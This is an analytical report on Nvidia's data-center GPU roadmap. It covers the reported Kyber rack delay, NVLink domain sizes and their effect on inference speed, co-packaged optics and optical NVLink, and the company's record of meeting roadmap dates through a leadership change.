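The delay looks more likely than not. SemiAnalysis named a specific part and a plausible reason, and Nvidia did not settle the argument by giving a date for Kyber. But almost all the coverage goes back to one series of posts, and no customer or board maker has publicly confirmed the delay. It seems sensible to plan for Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in 2027 and not to count on any Kyber racks that year.

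### What a smaller domain costs

A delay to Kyber would not necessarily reduce the total computing power Nvidia delivers. For example, 1,440 Rubin Ultra GPUs would fill ten Kyber racks or twenty Oberon racks and do the same number of operations per second in either. The Oberon racks take up more floor space, but total computing power depends mainly on how many GPUs Nvidia can make and its customers can power.

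The Next Web adds that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's data center compute revenue to beat Wall Street's forecasts by 20% in the second half of fiscal 2027. That period ends in January 2027, before Rubin Ultra is due, so the forecast shows strong demand for current racks but not the effect of losing Kyber.

The reported change from four dies to two is a separate loss. Together, the two changes leave a Rubin Ultra domain with a quarter of the dies Nvidia announced:

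| NVLink domain | Compute dies | FP4 exaflops (sparse) | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) | 144 | 3.6 | 20.7 TB |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 as announced | 576 | 14.4 | 147 TB |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144, two-die packages | 288 | about 7.2 | 55 TB |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72, two-die packages | 144 | about 3.6 | 28 TB |

The last two rows assume the rumoured 12-high memory stacks, which give 384 GB per package. On those assumptions, the largest Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 would have a third more memory than the rack Nvidia is already shipping and about the same computing power.

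The smaller domain matters more for larger models. In decode, 144 GPUs read the weights in half the time 72 need, but a larger domain doesn't shorten the time the GPUs spend exchanging results. The estimates below assume 1 millisecond per token for those exchanges, weights in NVFP4, Rubin's memory speed of 19.2 terabytes per second, and enough simultaneous users that each pass needs every weight.

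| Weights in the model | Tokens per second per user, 72 GPUs | With 144 GPUs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 711 | 831 | 17% |
| 10 trillion | 197 | 330 | 67% |
| 30 trillion | 76 | 141 | 86% |

Doubling the domain nearly doubles the speed of a 30-trillion-weight model but helps a trillion-weight model little, because the exchanges already take most of the smaller model's time.

Very large models also leave less memory for users. Thirty trillion weights fill 17 TB, which leaves about 11 TB of a 72-GPU domain's memory for KV caches. At 10 GB per user, that is enough for about 1,080 users, or 15 per GPU. A 144-GPU domain has room for about 3,840, or 27 per GPU, because twice as many GPUs share one copy of the weights.

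An operator can get this memory back by splitting the model between two Oberon racks, with the first half of the layers in one and the second half in the other. Each token's data then crosses the slower scale-out network once, instead of at every layer. But the racks must process each token one after the other. Each rack reads half the weights with 72 GPUs, so the total reading time is still 12 milliseconds, compared with 6 in a single 144-GPU domain. Both racks can work on other users' tokens in the meantime, so total output suffers less than the speed of any one answer.

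Training should be affected less, because its traffic between domains tolerates more delay. The exception is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts need more than 72 GPUs, because every mixture-of-experts layer would then have to send some of its traffic over the scale-out network.

SemiAnalysis said AMD's MI500X and an upcoming Google TPU could offer larger domains than Rubin Ultra. By these estimates, that advantage would matter most to developers who want fast answers from models with ten trillion weights or more.

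## Optical NVLink and co-packaged optics

Two of the NVLink domains on Nvidia's roadmap, the NVL576 (eight Oberon racks) and the NVL1152 (eight Kyber racks), are too large for copper. Nvidia plans to link the racks with co-packaged optics (CPO), which puts the parts that convert electrical signals into light inside a chip's package. Nvidia already sells Ethernet and InfiniBand switches with CPO, and their measured performance is the best available guide to optical NVLink.

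### The path of a bit

When a GPU in an NVL576 sends data to a GPU in another rack, the data first travels over copper to a switch chip in the sender's rack. It moves along parallel lanes, each carrying 200 gigabits per second as a stream of pulses. Each pulse has one of four voltages, so it encodes two bits. The switch chip reads the destination and forwards the data to a port that leads out of the rack.

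An optical engine there turns the pulses into light. In Nvidia's existing switches, each engine is an electronic chip stacked with a photonic chip, which guides light through narrow channels. TSMC makes both chips and joins them by hybrid bonding (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, 2026). TSMC calls the process COUPE.

The light comes from a laser in a separate module, because silicon cannot produce laser light efficiently, according to SEMI's *Co-Packaged Optics at Scale*. The laser shines steadily, and its brightness is varied by a micro-ring modulator on the photonic chip, a tiny loop beside the main channel. Light of one wavelength builds up inside the loop, so less of it continues along the channel. A voltage on the loop shifts that wavelength slightly, which makes the outgoing light brighter or dimmer. Heat shifts it too, so the electronic chip also controls small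 heaters that keep the loop at the right wavelength.

The light then enters a glass fibre, where it takes about 100 nanoseconds to travel 20 metres. At the far end, a detector turns the brightness back into an electric current, an amplifier strengthens the current, and a second switch chip receives the pulses. That chip sends them over another fibre to a switch in the destination rack, which delivers them to the GPU over copper. In total, the bit crosses three switch chips and two fibres, compared with one switch chip and no fibre between two GPUs in the same rack.

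### Three places for the converter

Most data centers convert signals to light in pluggable modules, small boxes that technicians push into a switch's front panel. The electrical signal weakens badly over the 15–30 centimetres between the switch chip and the panel. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss at up to 22 decibels for a 200-gigabit lane, at which point less than 1% of the signal's power arrives. The module therefore needs a signal processor to reconstruct the pulses. A 1.6-terabit module draws about 30 watts, and the processor uses more than half of that, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*.

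With co-packaged optics, the signal loses only about 4 decibels, so roughly 40% of its power arrives and the engine doesn't need the signal processor. The difference of 18 decibels is a factor of 63, which is evidently the source of the "63X" better signal integrity figure in *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* (Shainer, 2025).

Near-package optics is a compromise that puts the engine on its own small substrate next to the chip's package, where a technician can still detach it. Nvidia attaches the engines of its Quantum-X InfiniBand switch through sockets, which comes close to near-package optics, but solders those of its Spectrum-X Ethernet switch in place.

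An engine's energy per bit is its power divided by its data rate in one direction. For a pluggable module, 30 watts divided by 1.6 terabits per second is about 19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit.

| | Pluggable module | Near-package optics | Co-packaged optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the converter | Front panel | Beside the package | Inside the package |
| Electrical loss | Up to 22 dB | Between the other two | About 4 dB |
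| Energy per bit | 19–21 pJ | Between the other two | 5–7 pJ |
| Cost of optics for a 115 Tb/s switch | $72,000 | – | $35,000–40,000 before the switch maker's margin |
| Average time between failures, per 400 Gb/s port | 0.5–1 million hours | – | 2.6 million hours |
| Repair | Swap the module | Detach the engine | Swap the laser module; a failed engine may disable the switch |

The most independent power figures come from Meta, which tested Broadcom switches. For every 800 gigabits per second, Meta measured 5.4 watts with co-packaged optics and 15 watts with a pluggable module, a saving of about 65%. Nvidia's own figures are 9 watts with co-packaged optics and 30 watts with a pluggable module, a saving of 70%. In a newer post, Nvidia claims a fivefold reduction, which would mean 6 watts if the comparison is still with 30.

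Buyers may not save money on the optics themselves. Patel and colleagues calculate that at a 60% gross margin, a switch maker would charge $80,000–90,000 for the co-packaged parts, more than the pluggable modules cost. Co-packaged optics also come with the switch, so buyers lose the wide choice of suppliers they have with pluggable modules.

Patel and colleagues estimate that using co-packaged optics in the scale-out network would reduce a whole cluster's power use by only 2–4% and its cost by 3–7%, because the network accounts for a small part of both. The higher figures require a switch with enough ports to eliminate one layer of the network. NVLink carries far more data per GPU than the scale-out network, so the same savings per bit add up to much more.

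### Failures and repairs

Meta ran 15 of Broadcom's switches for about 325 days, a total of 15 million port-hours. The table's figure of 2.6 million hours between failures comes from that test. The figure for similar pluggable modules across Meta's data centers is 550,000 hours. Patel and colleagues consider the result encouraging but caution that a laboratory test of 15 switches does not show how reliable thousands would be when exposed to dust and changing temperatures. Converge Digest reports that Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours on a second generation of equipment but still wants longer tests before it settles on a failure rate.

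Lasers are the parts that fail most often, so Nvidia puts them in modules on the front panel, where it says technicians can replace them easily. The modules also keep the lasers away from the hot switch chip. But some light is lost at every connection between the laser and the modulator, so each laser has to supply about 280 milliwatts, and stronger lasers run hotter and age faster. Each laser feeds four lanes, so 1.6 terabits per second requires two lasers, compared with eight in the pluggable modules on Shainer's slide.

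A failure elsewhere in the package is harder to repair. When a pluggable module breaks, the operator loses one link and a technician swaps the module. A broken optical engine can disable several ports. Converge Digest quotes Meta's Alduino asking, "If a CPO port fails, do I lose a switch node?"

On 16 November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced the first large deployment, in which Nvidia's photonic switches connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its Quebec site. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that throughput in Lambda's benchmarks was the same as with pluggable modules, while delay was 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across a larger group of racks. The optics ran at a median of 36 °C instead of 51 °C. Cooler parts should last longer, but the switches have run for only weeks, which is too short to confirm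 Nvidia's claim of up to 15 times the reliability. They are also part of the scale-out network, so the deployment tests the optical parts but not NVLink.

### The power sum for NVLink

Nvidia announced 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, counting both directions. That is 1.8 terabytes, or 14.4 terabits, per second each way. At 10 picojoules per bit, converting this much data takes 144 watts, and at 5 picojoules it takes 72. The other end of the fibre uses the same amount of power.

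| Energy per bit | Watts per GPU, one end of the fibre | Watts per GPU, both ends | Share of 2.5 kW per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.75 pJ (pluggable, Nvidia's figure) | 270 | 540 | 22% |
| 10 pJ | 144 | 288 | 12% |
| 5.6 pJ (co-packaged, Nvidia's figure) | 81 | 162 | 6% |
| 5 pJ | 72 | 144 | 6% |

The last column uses the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU that Nvidia allows for a whole Rubin data center. Nvidia now lists a lower NVLink speed, 3 terabytes per second, which would cut all these figures by a sixth.

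The same method gives 19.4 kilowatts for optical links in the Blackwell NVL72, close to Huang's estimate of 20 kilowatts. Each of the rack's 72 GPUs sends 7.2 terabits per second each way, so pluggable modules at both ends would need 270 watts per GPU.

Feynman will probably need more NVLink bandwidth than Rubin. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that bandwidth per rack will rise from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman. In a Kyber rack with 144 GPUs, that is about 7 terabytes per second per GPU, twice what Nvidia announced for Rubin. At 5.6 picojoules per bit, optical links would then use about 320 watts per GPU, counting both ends. The doubled bandwidth would offset much of the power saved by co-packaged optics.

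### Two layers of switches

In a single-layer network, every switch connects directly to every GPU, so the number of ports on a switch limits the size of the domain. A second layer raises that limit. Each first-layer switch with k ports uses half of them for GPUs and half for links to the second layer. Each second-layer switch also has k ports, so it can connect to k first-layer switches. The two layers can therefore connect k × k/2 = k²/2 GPUs without blocking, meaning that all of them can send at full speed at once.

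The NVLink 7 switch planned for Rubin Ultra has 144 ports of 200 gigabits per second, according to Patel and colleagues. By the formula, two layers of these switches could connect up to 10,368 endpoints. A 1,152-GPU domain needs only 48 ports per switch. Port count is therefore unlikely to prevent Nvidia from connecting 1,152 GPUs with two layers, but it affects how many switch chips the network needs.

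Nvidia has confirmed that the NVL576 will use two layers, though not how many switches it will have. One possible layout is easy to work out, because each GPU has 72 lanes and the domain consists of eight groups of 72. Nvidia could build 72 identical networks side by side, each with one lane from every GPU:

- Each rack has one first-layer switch per network, with 72 ports for the rack's GPUs and 72 for fibres out of the rack.
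- Four second-layer switches connect the eight racks. They have 4 × 144 = 576 ports, one for each fibre.

All 72 networks together need 864 switch chips. Eight separate racks would need 288, so joining them at full speed triples the number.

This layout also needs optics for 10,368 fibre ends, each running at 1.6 terabits per second. Patel and colleagues assume a generic pluggable module costs $1,000, which would bring the total to $10.4 million, or $18,000 per GPU. Nvidia has built a working NVL576 prototype, called Polyphe, with Blackwell GPUs and pluggable modules. Patel and colleagues concluded that the cost of the modules made such a Blackwell system uneconomic. Co-packaged parts might not be much cheaper once Nvidia adds its margin, but they would use 162 watts per GPU instead of 540.

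Failures would be frequent at this size. The 10,368 fibre ends are equivalent to 41,472 ports of 400 gigabits per second. At Meta's failure rates, one port would fail about every 13 hours with pluggable modules and every 63 hours with co-packaged optics. An operator could tolerate these failures if the network routed around them. In the layout above, if a whole first-layer switch failed, each GPU in that rack would lose 1 of its 72 lanes. Nvidia already designs its Rubin racks to keep running with several switch trays out of service.

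Nvidia could save money by installing fewer fibres than full speed requires, but this could slow traffic between racks. If a GPU communicates equally with all the others in an eight-rack domain, seven eighths of its data leaves the rack. With half the fibres, that traffic would run at about 57% of full speed.

The NVL1152 has eight groups of 144 GPUs. A first-layer switch would need 288 ports to connect to every GPU in a rack, as in the layout above, which is twice as many as the NVLink 7 switch reportedly has. Switches with fewer ports would work, but some traffic between GPUs in the same rack would have to pass through the second layer. Nvidia has not published the design of the NVLink 8 switch. The Next Platform expects two layers but says it can't be sure without knowing the number of ports.

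### Copper inside the rack?

The roadmap's label, "NVLink 8 CPO", does not specify which chips will have optics. In March 2026 Huang told financial analysts that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO", which suggests optical links from the GPUs themselves. Nvidia's technical post mentions optics only for the links between racks. Patel and colleagues expect copper between the GPUs and the first-layer switches, with optics only on the switch side, because that is cheaper and easier to make reliably. The Next Platform also thinks the GPUs could keep copper, and compares the arrangement to older Cray supercomputers, which had copper inside the rack and optical links between racks.

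The bandwidth Chen reports would be hard to reach with copper. Rubin already sends data in both directions over the same pair of wires, and Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia has not been able to double the speed of each lane again. If they are right, doubling the bandwidth per GPU would take twice as many wires, all of which would have to run through the troublesome midplane in a Kyber rack. Either Feynman's GPUs get some optical links after all, or the midplane gets more complicated, or the bandwidth falls short of 1,000 terabytes per second.

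The edge of a chip is also running out of room for connections. Engineers measure the data rate per millimetre of edge, which APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) calls beachfront density. Patel and colleagues put this at about 0.4 terabits per second for today's long-distance electrical links and up to 10 for very short links across a silicon interposer. An optical engine on the interposer could use those short links, then send the data any distance by fibre.

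In October, Nvidia presented a prototype with the optical engines on the interposer next to the processors. *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs* (Liang, 2026) describes it as meant for after 2028. *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the technology is still at the research stage and has no product date. It is therefore unlikely to be ready for the first Feynman GPUs.

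### What a large domain is for

A larger NVLink domain lets an operator spread a mixture-of-experts model across more GPUs, so each GPU has fewer weights to read. If a layer has 256 experts, each GPU in a 72-GPU domain has to hold three or four, while each GPU in a 256-GPU domain could hold one. Beyond 256 GPUs, the operator has to split or copy experts, and the benefit shrinks.

As in a Kyber rack, sharing one copy of the model also frees memory. Eight Oberon racks of two-die Rubin Ultra GPUs, with the rumoured 384 GB each, would have 221 terabytes of memory. Storing a copy of a 30-trillion-weight model in each rack would leave 86 terabytes for users' KV caches, compared with 204 if the racks shared one copy over NVLink.

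Optical links can also be used to process long prompts. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) describes a system in which several 72-GPU groups process one long prompt together, then separate again to handle short ones. The groups exchange attention data while processing the long prompt, so they need fast links between racks. Madhavan works for Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects.

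The benefit for decode depends on model size. The estimates below use the same assumptions as those for a Kyber rack, including 1 millisecond per token for exchanging results. They also assume that the second layer of switches adds a microsecond to each of the 120 exchanges per token.

| Weights in the model | Tokens per second per user, 144 GPUs, one layer | 576 GPUs, two layers | 1,152 GPUs, two layers |
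|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 831 | 854 | 873 |
| 10 trillion | 330 | 614 | 728 |
| 30 trillion | 141 | 378 | 531 |

A model with a trillion weights runs only 5% faster on eight times as many GPUs. If the second layer added 2 microseconds per exchange instead of 1, the model would run slower on the largest domain than on a single Kyber rack. A 30-trillion-weight model runs almost four times as fast, but the last doubling, from 576 to 1,152 GPUs, adds only 41%. Feynman's faster memory would make returns diminish sooner, because reading the weights would take less of the total time.

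The NVL1152 is therefore worth its extra switches and fibres mainly for models far above a trillion weights or for very long contexts. An operator with smaller models could serve more users by running those models in separate racks.

### When optical NVLink will arrive

In March 2026 Nvidia announced optical NVLink for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. Its technical post called the NVL576 the "flagship" of three Rubin Ultra domain sizes. The other two, the NVL72 and NVL144, use copper. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* cites a Nikkei xTech report that Nvidia brought co-packaged optics forward from 2033 to 2028, with Feynman.

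In January, before Nvidia announced the earlier date, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that suppliers would not be ready to ship tens of millions of co-packaged optical connections for Rubin Ultra, and that Feynman looked like the real starting point. After the keynote, they expected Nvidia to make the NVL576 only in small numbers for testing, and noted that Nvidia had not confirmed whether it would use co-packaged optics or pluggable modules. In July, SemiAnalysis said that the NVLink switch with co-packaged optics would not arrive until Feynman, The Decoder reported.

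The figure of tens of millions is plausible. The NVL576 layout above needs 18 optical engines per GPU, each handling 1.6 terabits per second and using two lasers. A million GPUs would need 18 million engines and 36 million lasers, or 9 million engines if each handles 3.2 terabits per second.

Packaging is another obstacle, because one bad connection can ruin an expensive switch. Nvidia's Spectrum-X switch package has 32 optical engines. If each attachment succeeded 99% of the time, only 72% of packages would have no fault. Nvidia tests the engines first and claims a "guaranteed 100% yield" from this screening. Screening can keep bad engines out, but it can't guarantee that every good one survives soldering. The package also measures 110 by 110 millimetres, according to Patel and colleagues, and its large size makes it more likely to warp.

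Nvidia and its suppliers can work through these problems in scale-out switches before NVLink depends on the solutions. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) says Nvidia uses the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches to keep manufacturing costs down. The InfiniBand chip and the reported NVLink 7 switch have the same total bandwidth, 28.8 terabits per second each way. Nvidia now says its photonic Ethernet switches are in full production, so the parts exist in some volume.

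The accounts disagree less than they seem to. Nvidia has not publicly withdrawn the NVL576, and SemiAnalysis allowed for a small number of them. Rojas cites industry reports that production for scale-up networks will begin to grow in 2027 and that customers will install the systems in 2028. On that schedule, Nvidia could deliver a few NVL576 systems in 2027 while barely increasing the amount of optical NVLink in use that year.

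The NVL1152 is a bigger risk because it depends on the Kyber rack as well as the optics. If Kyber is late, Nvidia could use optical links to join eight Oberon racks into one domain, which doesn't require a midplane. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to offer Feynman in Oberon racks too, so a 576-GPU Feynman domain looks feasible, although Nvidia has not announced one.

### The optical interconnect agreement and rival plans

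Mujtaba reports that in March 2026 a group of companies including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI established the Optical Compute Interconnect Multi-Source Agreement, or OCI MSA. In a multi-source agreement, companies agree on common specifications so that parts from different suppliers work together. This addresses one of the main objections to co-packaged optics, that buyers come to depend on a single switch maker. According to Converge Digest, Meta sees OCI as a key enabler, provided the industry develops parts that work together reliably.

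Nvidia can support the agreement without opening up NVLink. A shared optical specification can cover the light and the fibres while each company keeps its own data protocols. Counterpoint Research describes Nvidia's strategy as based on vertical integration, with support for open standards where they make sense. Common parts could reduce costs for both Nvidia and its competitors.

Several competitors have similar schedules. AMD is reportedly developing co-packaged optics with the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and could introduce them with its MI500 GPUs in about 2028. The start-up Celestial AI expects its sales to reach a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues believe most of those sales will come from optical links for Amazon's Trainium 4 chips.

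Broadcom shipped co-packaged switches before Nvidia did, though in small numbers. Broadcom and the optical start-up Ayar Labs both plan to move to TSMC's COUPE process for future products, so Nvidia may have to compete with them for TSMC's output of optical engines just as it starts to need millions of them.

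## How often new chips arrive and how well the dates have held

Nvidia releases a new GPU architecture about every two years, with an enlarged version in the year between. Blackwell came in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. An architecture is the basic design of a GPU's arithmetic units, caches and instructions, and developing one takes years. The enlarged version keeps most of that design, so Nvidia can finish it sooner.

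Blackwell Ultra has the same two-die layout as Blackwell. Nvidia gave up most of the chip's high-precision scientific arithmetic to speed up 4-bit arithmetic from 10 to 15 dense petaflops, and used taller memory stacks to raise capacity from 192 to 288 GB. The four-die Rubin Ultra would have been a much bigger step, but if Nvidia has gone back to two dies, as reports suggest, it will be closer to an ordinary mid-cycle upgrade.

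The same pattern would put an enlarged Feynman in 2029. The Next Platform considers a "Feynman Ultra" likely, perhaps with an updated LPU, but Nvidia has not announced one.

### Several generations in development at once

As with its CPUs, Nvidia has to develop more than one GPU at a time. If each architecture takes about four years, Nvidia needs two teams in parallel, plus engineers for the enlarged versions. Its own statements show the overlap. In August 2025 it said the Rubin platform's chips were at the factory, while it was still increasing production of Blackwell Ultra. Rubin Ultra was taping out in March 2026, five months before the first Vera Rubin rack shipped.

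This pace leaves Nvidia little time to apply what customers learn from one chip to the next. By the time customers were running Rubin racks, Nvidia had already sent a design for Rubin Ultra to the factory. What they learn can still shape Feynman, but changing Rubin Ultra would require a costly revision.

Rubin's chips were at the factory at least 12 months before the first racks shipped. If Feynman needs as long, Nvidia has to send its design to TSMC by about the summer of 2027 to ship in the summer of 2028, and by the end of 2027 to ship in 2028 at all. Missing those deadlines would be an early sign that the 2028 plan is slipping. Feynman's stacked dies could easily take longer to test than Rubin's flat package, which would make both deadlines earlier.

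### Why Nvidia publishes its plans

Nvidia published regular roadmaps from 2012 to 2017, then kept its plans private for a few years, according to The Next Platform. The current series of roadmaps began in October 2023 with a slide in a financial presentation, which was also the first sign of yearly releases. The Next Platform had to add missing products to that slide and correct the calendar years on its columns.

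Customers need time to arrange land, power and cooling, and those that start building too late may lose their GPUs to another customer. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that the company allocates its limited supply mainly by whether a customer's site and financing are ready, and charges everyone the same prices.

Amazon's cloud division agreed in August 2026 to deploy another 2 million GPUs by the second quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2029, according to the earnings-call transcript in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That quarter ends in July 2028, shortly before Feynman is due, so most of those GPUs will probably be Blackwell, Rubin or Rubin Ultra.

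Publishing a roadmap also has a drawback, since it gives buyers a reason to wait for a better chip. The drawback is small while demand exceeds supply, because a cloud company that waits a year gives up a year of rental income.

### What the roadmaps promised and what shipped

A product's announcement, first shipment and arrival in volume can be more than a year apart, and Nvidia's wording doesn't always distinguish them. Huang said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in "full production". But Nvidia only began to increase production of its components in the spring, and shipped the first racks that brought in revenue in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Later that month Nvidia again described the platform as "now in full production". Nvidia evidently uses the phrase both for chips that are still being made and for finished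 systems that customers can use.

The table compares the four roadmaps with what happened. "Volume" means a quarter with roughly $10 billion or more in sales, or a comparable sign of large deliveries.

| GPU | Promised date, by roadmap | First shipment | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper with more memory) | October 2023: 2024 | Spring 2024 | August–October 2024 |
| Blackwell | October 2023: 2024 | Samples in August–October 2024, sales from November | November 2024–January 2025; racks in spring 2025 |
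| "X100" | October 2023: 2025 | None under that name | – |
| Blackwell Ultra | June 2024: 2025; March 2025: second half of 2025 | July 2025 | August–October 2025 |
| Rubin | June 2024: 2026; March 2025: second half of 2026; March 2026: 2026 | August 2026 | August–October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024: 2027; March 2025: second half of 2027; March 2026: 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| Feynman | March 2025: 2028; March 2026: 2028 | Not yet due | – |

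It is hard to say whether Nvidia met its date for the X100. The October 2023 slide seemed to show a new architecture in 2025, a year after Blackwell. The Next Platform thought the X might be a placeholder and says the 2025 products turned out to be Blackwell. No new architecture arrived in 2025, and by June 2024 Nvidia had settled on releasing one every two years, with an Ultra version in between.

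Since then Nvidia has kept the planned release years but changed the products. In June 2024 it planned Rubin Ultra with 12 memory stacks. In March 2025 it raised the number to 16, and the reported two-die version would have eight. Nvidia planned to pair Feynman with the Vera CPU until it added Rosa to the roadmap in March 2026.

Nvidia has also kept a release on schedule by dropping a risky part. It had planned a new circuit board for Blackwell Ultra that would let technicians replace individual GPUs. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had returned to the old board because of installation problems, and Blackwell Ultra shipped on time. The finished Rubin's lower memory speed looks like a similar compromise.

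### Blackwell's late start

Huang unveiled Blackwell in March 2024. In May Nvidia told investors to expect production shipments by July, higher volumes from August to October, and working data centers by the end of its financial year in January. But in August news reports said a design flaw would delay the chip by at least three months. Nvidia confirmed that it had changed the GPU's mask, the template for printing the circuit, to improve yield.

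Analysts traced the flaw to the package, which warped because its parts expanded by different amounts when heated. Nvidia did not give that explanation, but Huang said in October that the flaw had kept yields low and was entirely Nvidia's fault. The company shipped about 13,000 sample GPUs between August and October. Sales began the following quarter and reached $11 billion by late January 2025.

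The NVL72 racks took longer. They were Nvidia's first large systems with liquid cooling and thousands of copper NVLink cables, and suppliers struggled with leaks, software bugs and faulty connections. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that suppliers had solved these problems. That month Nvidia said the largest cloud companies were each installing an average of nearly 1,000 racks a week.

Blackwell arrived in 2024, as promised, but its production shipments were about two quarters behind the May schedule. The racks did not reach large numbers until more than a year after the announcement, so a data center planned around Blackwell in 2024 would have opened late.

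### Vera Rubin's faster one

Vera Rubin's launch went much better. Production shipments began in August 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that month that Nvidia expected the platform to provide about 20% of data center revenue in the quarter ending 25 October. It provided just under 19%, or nearly $20 billion, which Shilov (2026) calls a record debut in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

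Nvidia told investors it can earn $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, so $20 billion pays for about half a gigawatt. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, that is around 200,000 GPUs, or 2,800 racks, in the first three months.

Nvidia calls this the fastest ramp in its history, but it said almost the same about the H200 in 2024 and Blackwell in early 2025. A company whose sales double every year can easily set such records. Relative to the size of the business, Blackwell ramped faster, with its first $11 billion making up 31% of data center revenue in that quarter.

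The largest cloud companies had Vera Rubin running in production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, Kerravala reports. The figure comes from Nvidia's own earnings call, but there is a plausible explanation for it. Rubin uses the second version of the Oberon rack, so suppliers already had experience building the design and data center staff had experience running it.

The rack may affect the schedule more than the GPU does. Rubin shipped when Nvidia had said it would, despite having a new GPU, CPU and type of memory. Blackwell had a new GPU and a new rack, and the rack was the last part to work properly. Kyber, another new rack, is the part of the 2027 plan that is reportedly more than a year late.

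### A new chief executive

Nvidia compiled this record under its co-founder Huang, whose resignation as president, chief executive and board member the company announced on 12 November 2026. Board chair Harvey Jones said the resignation followed the disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with Nvidia's code of conduct, according to Kerravala. Huang later offered to return, but Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate him. The board has hired Heidrick & Struggles for the search and will consider internal and external candidates.

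Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, is interim chief executive following Jensen Huang's resignation. *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (Williams, 2026) reports that the board expects the product roadmap to continue without interruption. When Nvidia reported its quarterly results five days after the announcement, Kress called the roadmap "on track" and kept the 2027 date for Rubin Ultra and the 2028 date for Feynman. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the share price had fallen all week but rose by more than 4% after the results.

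The quarter ended 18 days before Huang left, so its results are little evidence of how Nvidia performs without him. Kerravala finds the higher sales forecast more convincing, and adds that TSMC's leaders were at Nvidia's offices that week. He concludes that the company can carry out its existing plans but has yet to show who will decide its direction after that.

The development schedule supports that view. Rubin Ultra's design is largely finished, and Feynman's main features must already be settled if its design is to reach the factory in 2027. A new chief executive will have more influence over the architecture after Feynman, but could still affect these chips in a crisis that forces a choice between missing a date and shipping a lesser product. Huang repeatedly chose to keep the date, and a successor might not. Losing senior engineers would threaten the 2028 schedule more directly. Asked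 about keeping staff, Kress acknowledged "diverse opinions" among employees but said they remained committed to their work.

### What a 2028 date is worth

Five GPUs on these roadmaps, counting the X100, were due by now, and four shipped in the promised year. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives five out of seven, or 71%. If the X100 was only a placeholder, the record is four out of four and the corrected figure is 83%.

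The gaps between architectures also suggest when Feynman might ship. Nvidia's A100, the first Ampere GPU, shipped in May 2020, Hopper in about October 2022, Blackwell in November 2024 and Rubin in August 2026. These gaps are 29, 25 and 21 months. If Feynman followed Rubin by the same intervals, it would ship in January 2029, September 2028 or May 2028.

Neither method accounts for how much is new. Feynman combines stacked dies, custom memory, a new CPU, optical NVLink and probably a new manufacturing process, so in that respect it resembles Blackwell more than Rubin. But Nvidia can leave parts out. It could launch Feynman in Oberon racks with copper links and still say it had kept its promise.

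The chance of success therefore depends on what counts as Feynman. The following are judgments based on this record, not calculations:

| Event | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| A customer receives a Feynman system in 2028 | 75% |
| Feynman sales reach $10 billion in a quarter that ends by January 2029 | 45% |
| Customers install the NVL1152 in large numbers in 2028 | 10% |

The probability in the middle row is much lower than the one above it because recent architectures have all arrived in the second half of the year. If Feynman ships in August 2028 and production ramps up as quickly as Rubin's, it will be shipping in volume that autumn. If it ships in November and its racks take as long to ramp up as Blackwell's, large deployments will begin around the middle of 2029. A developer planning a training run on Feynman should expect to start it in 2029.

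### Do yearly releases wear out older chips?

Faster releases could make installed GPUs obsolete before they pay for themselves. In March 2025 Huang joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". This matters to lenders and shareholders because companies depreciate GPUs, which means they spread the cost over the years they expect to use them. A company that pays $6 billion for GPUs and expects to use them for six years records a cost of $1 billion a year. If it retires them after four, it has to write off the remaining $2 billion at once.

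Large buyers disagree on how many years to depreciate servers over. In early 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet assumed six years. Meta had just raised its assumption from five years to five and a half, while Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development as a reason. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that the true life was two to three years and that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said around the same time that he had avoided buying too much of any one generation of chips so that he wouldn't be stuck with years of depreciation on it.

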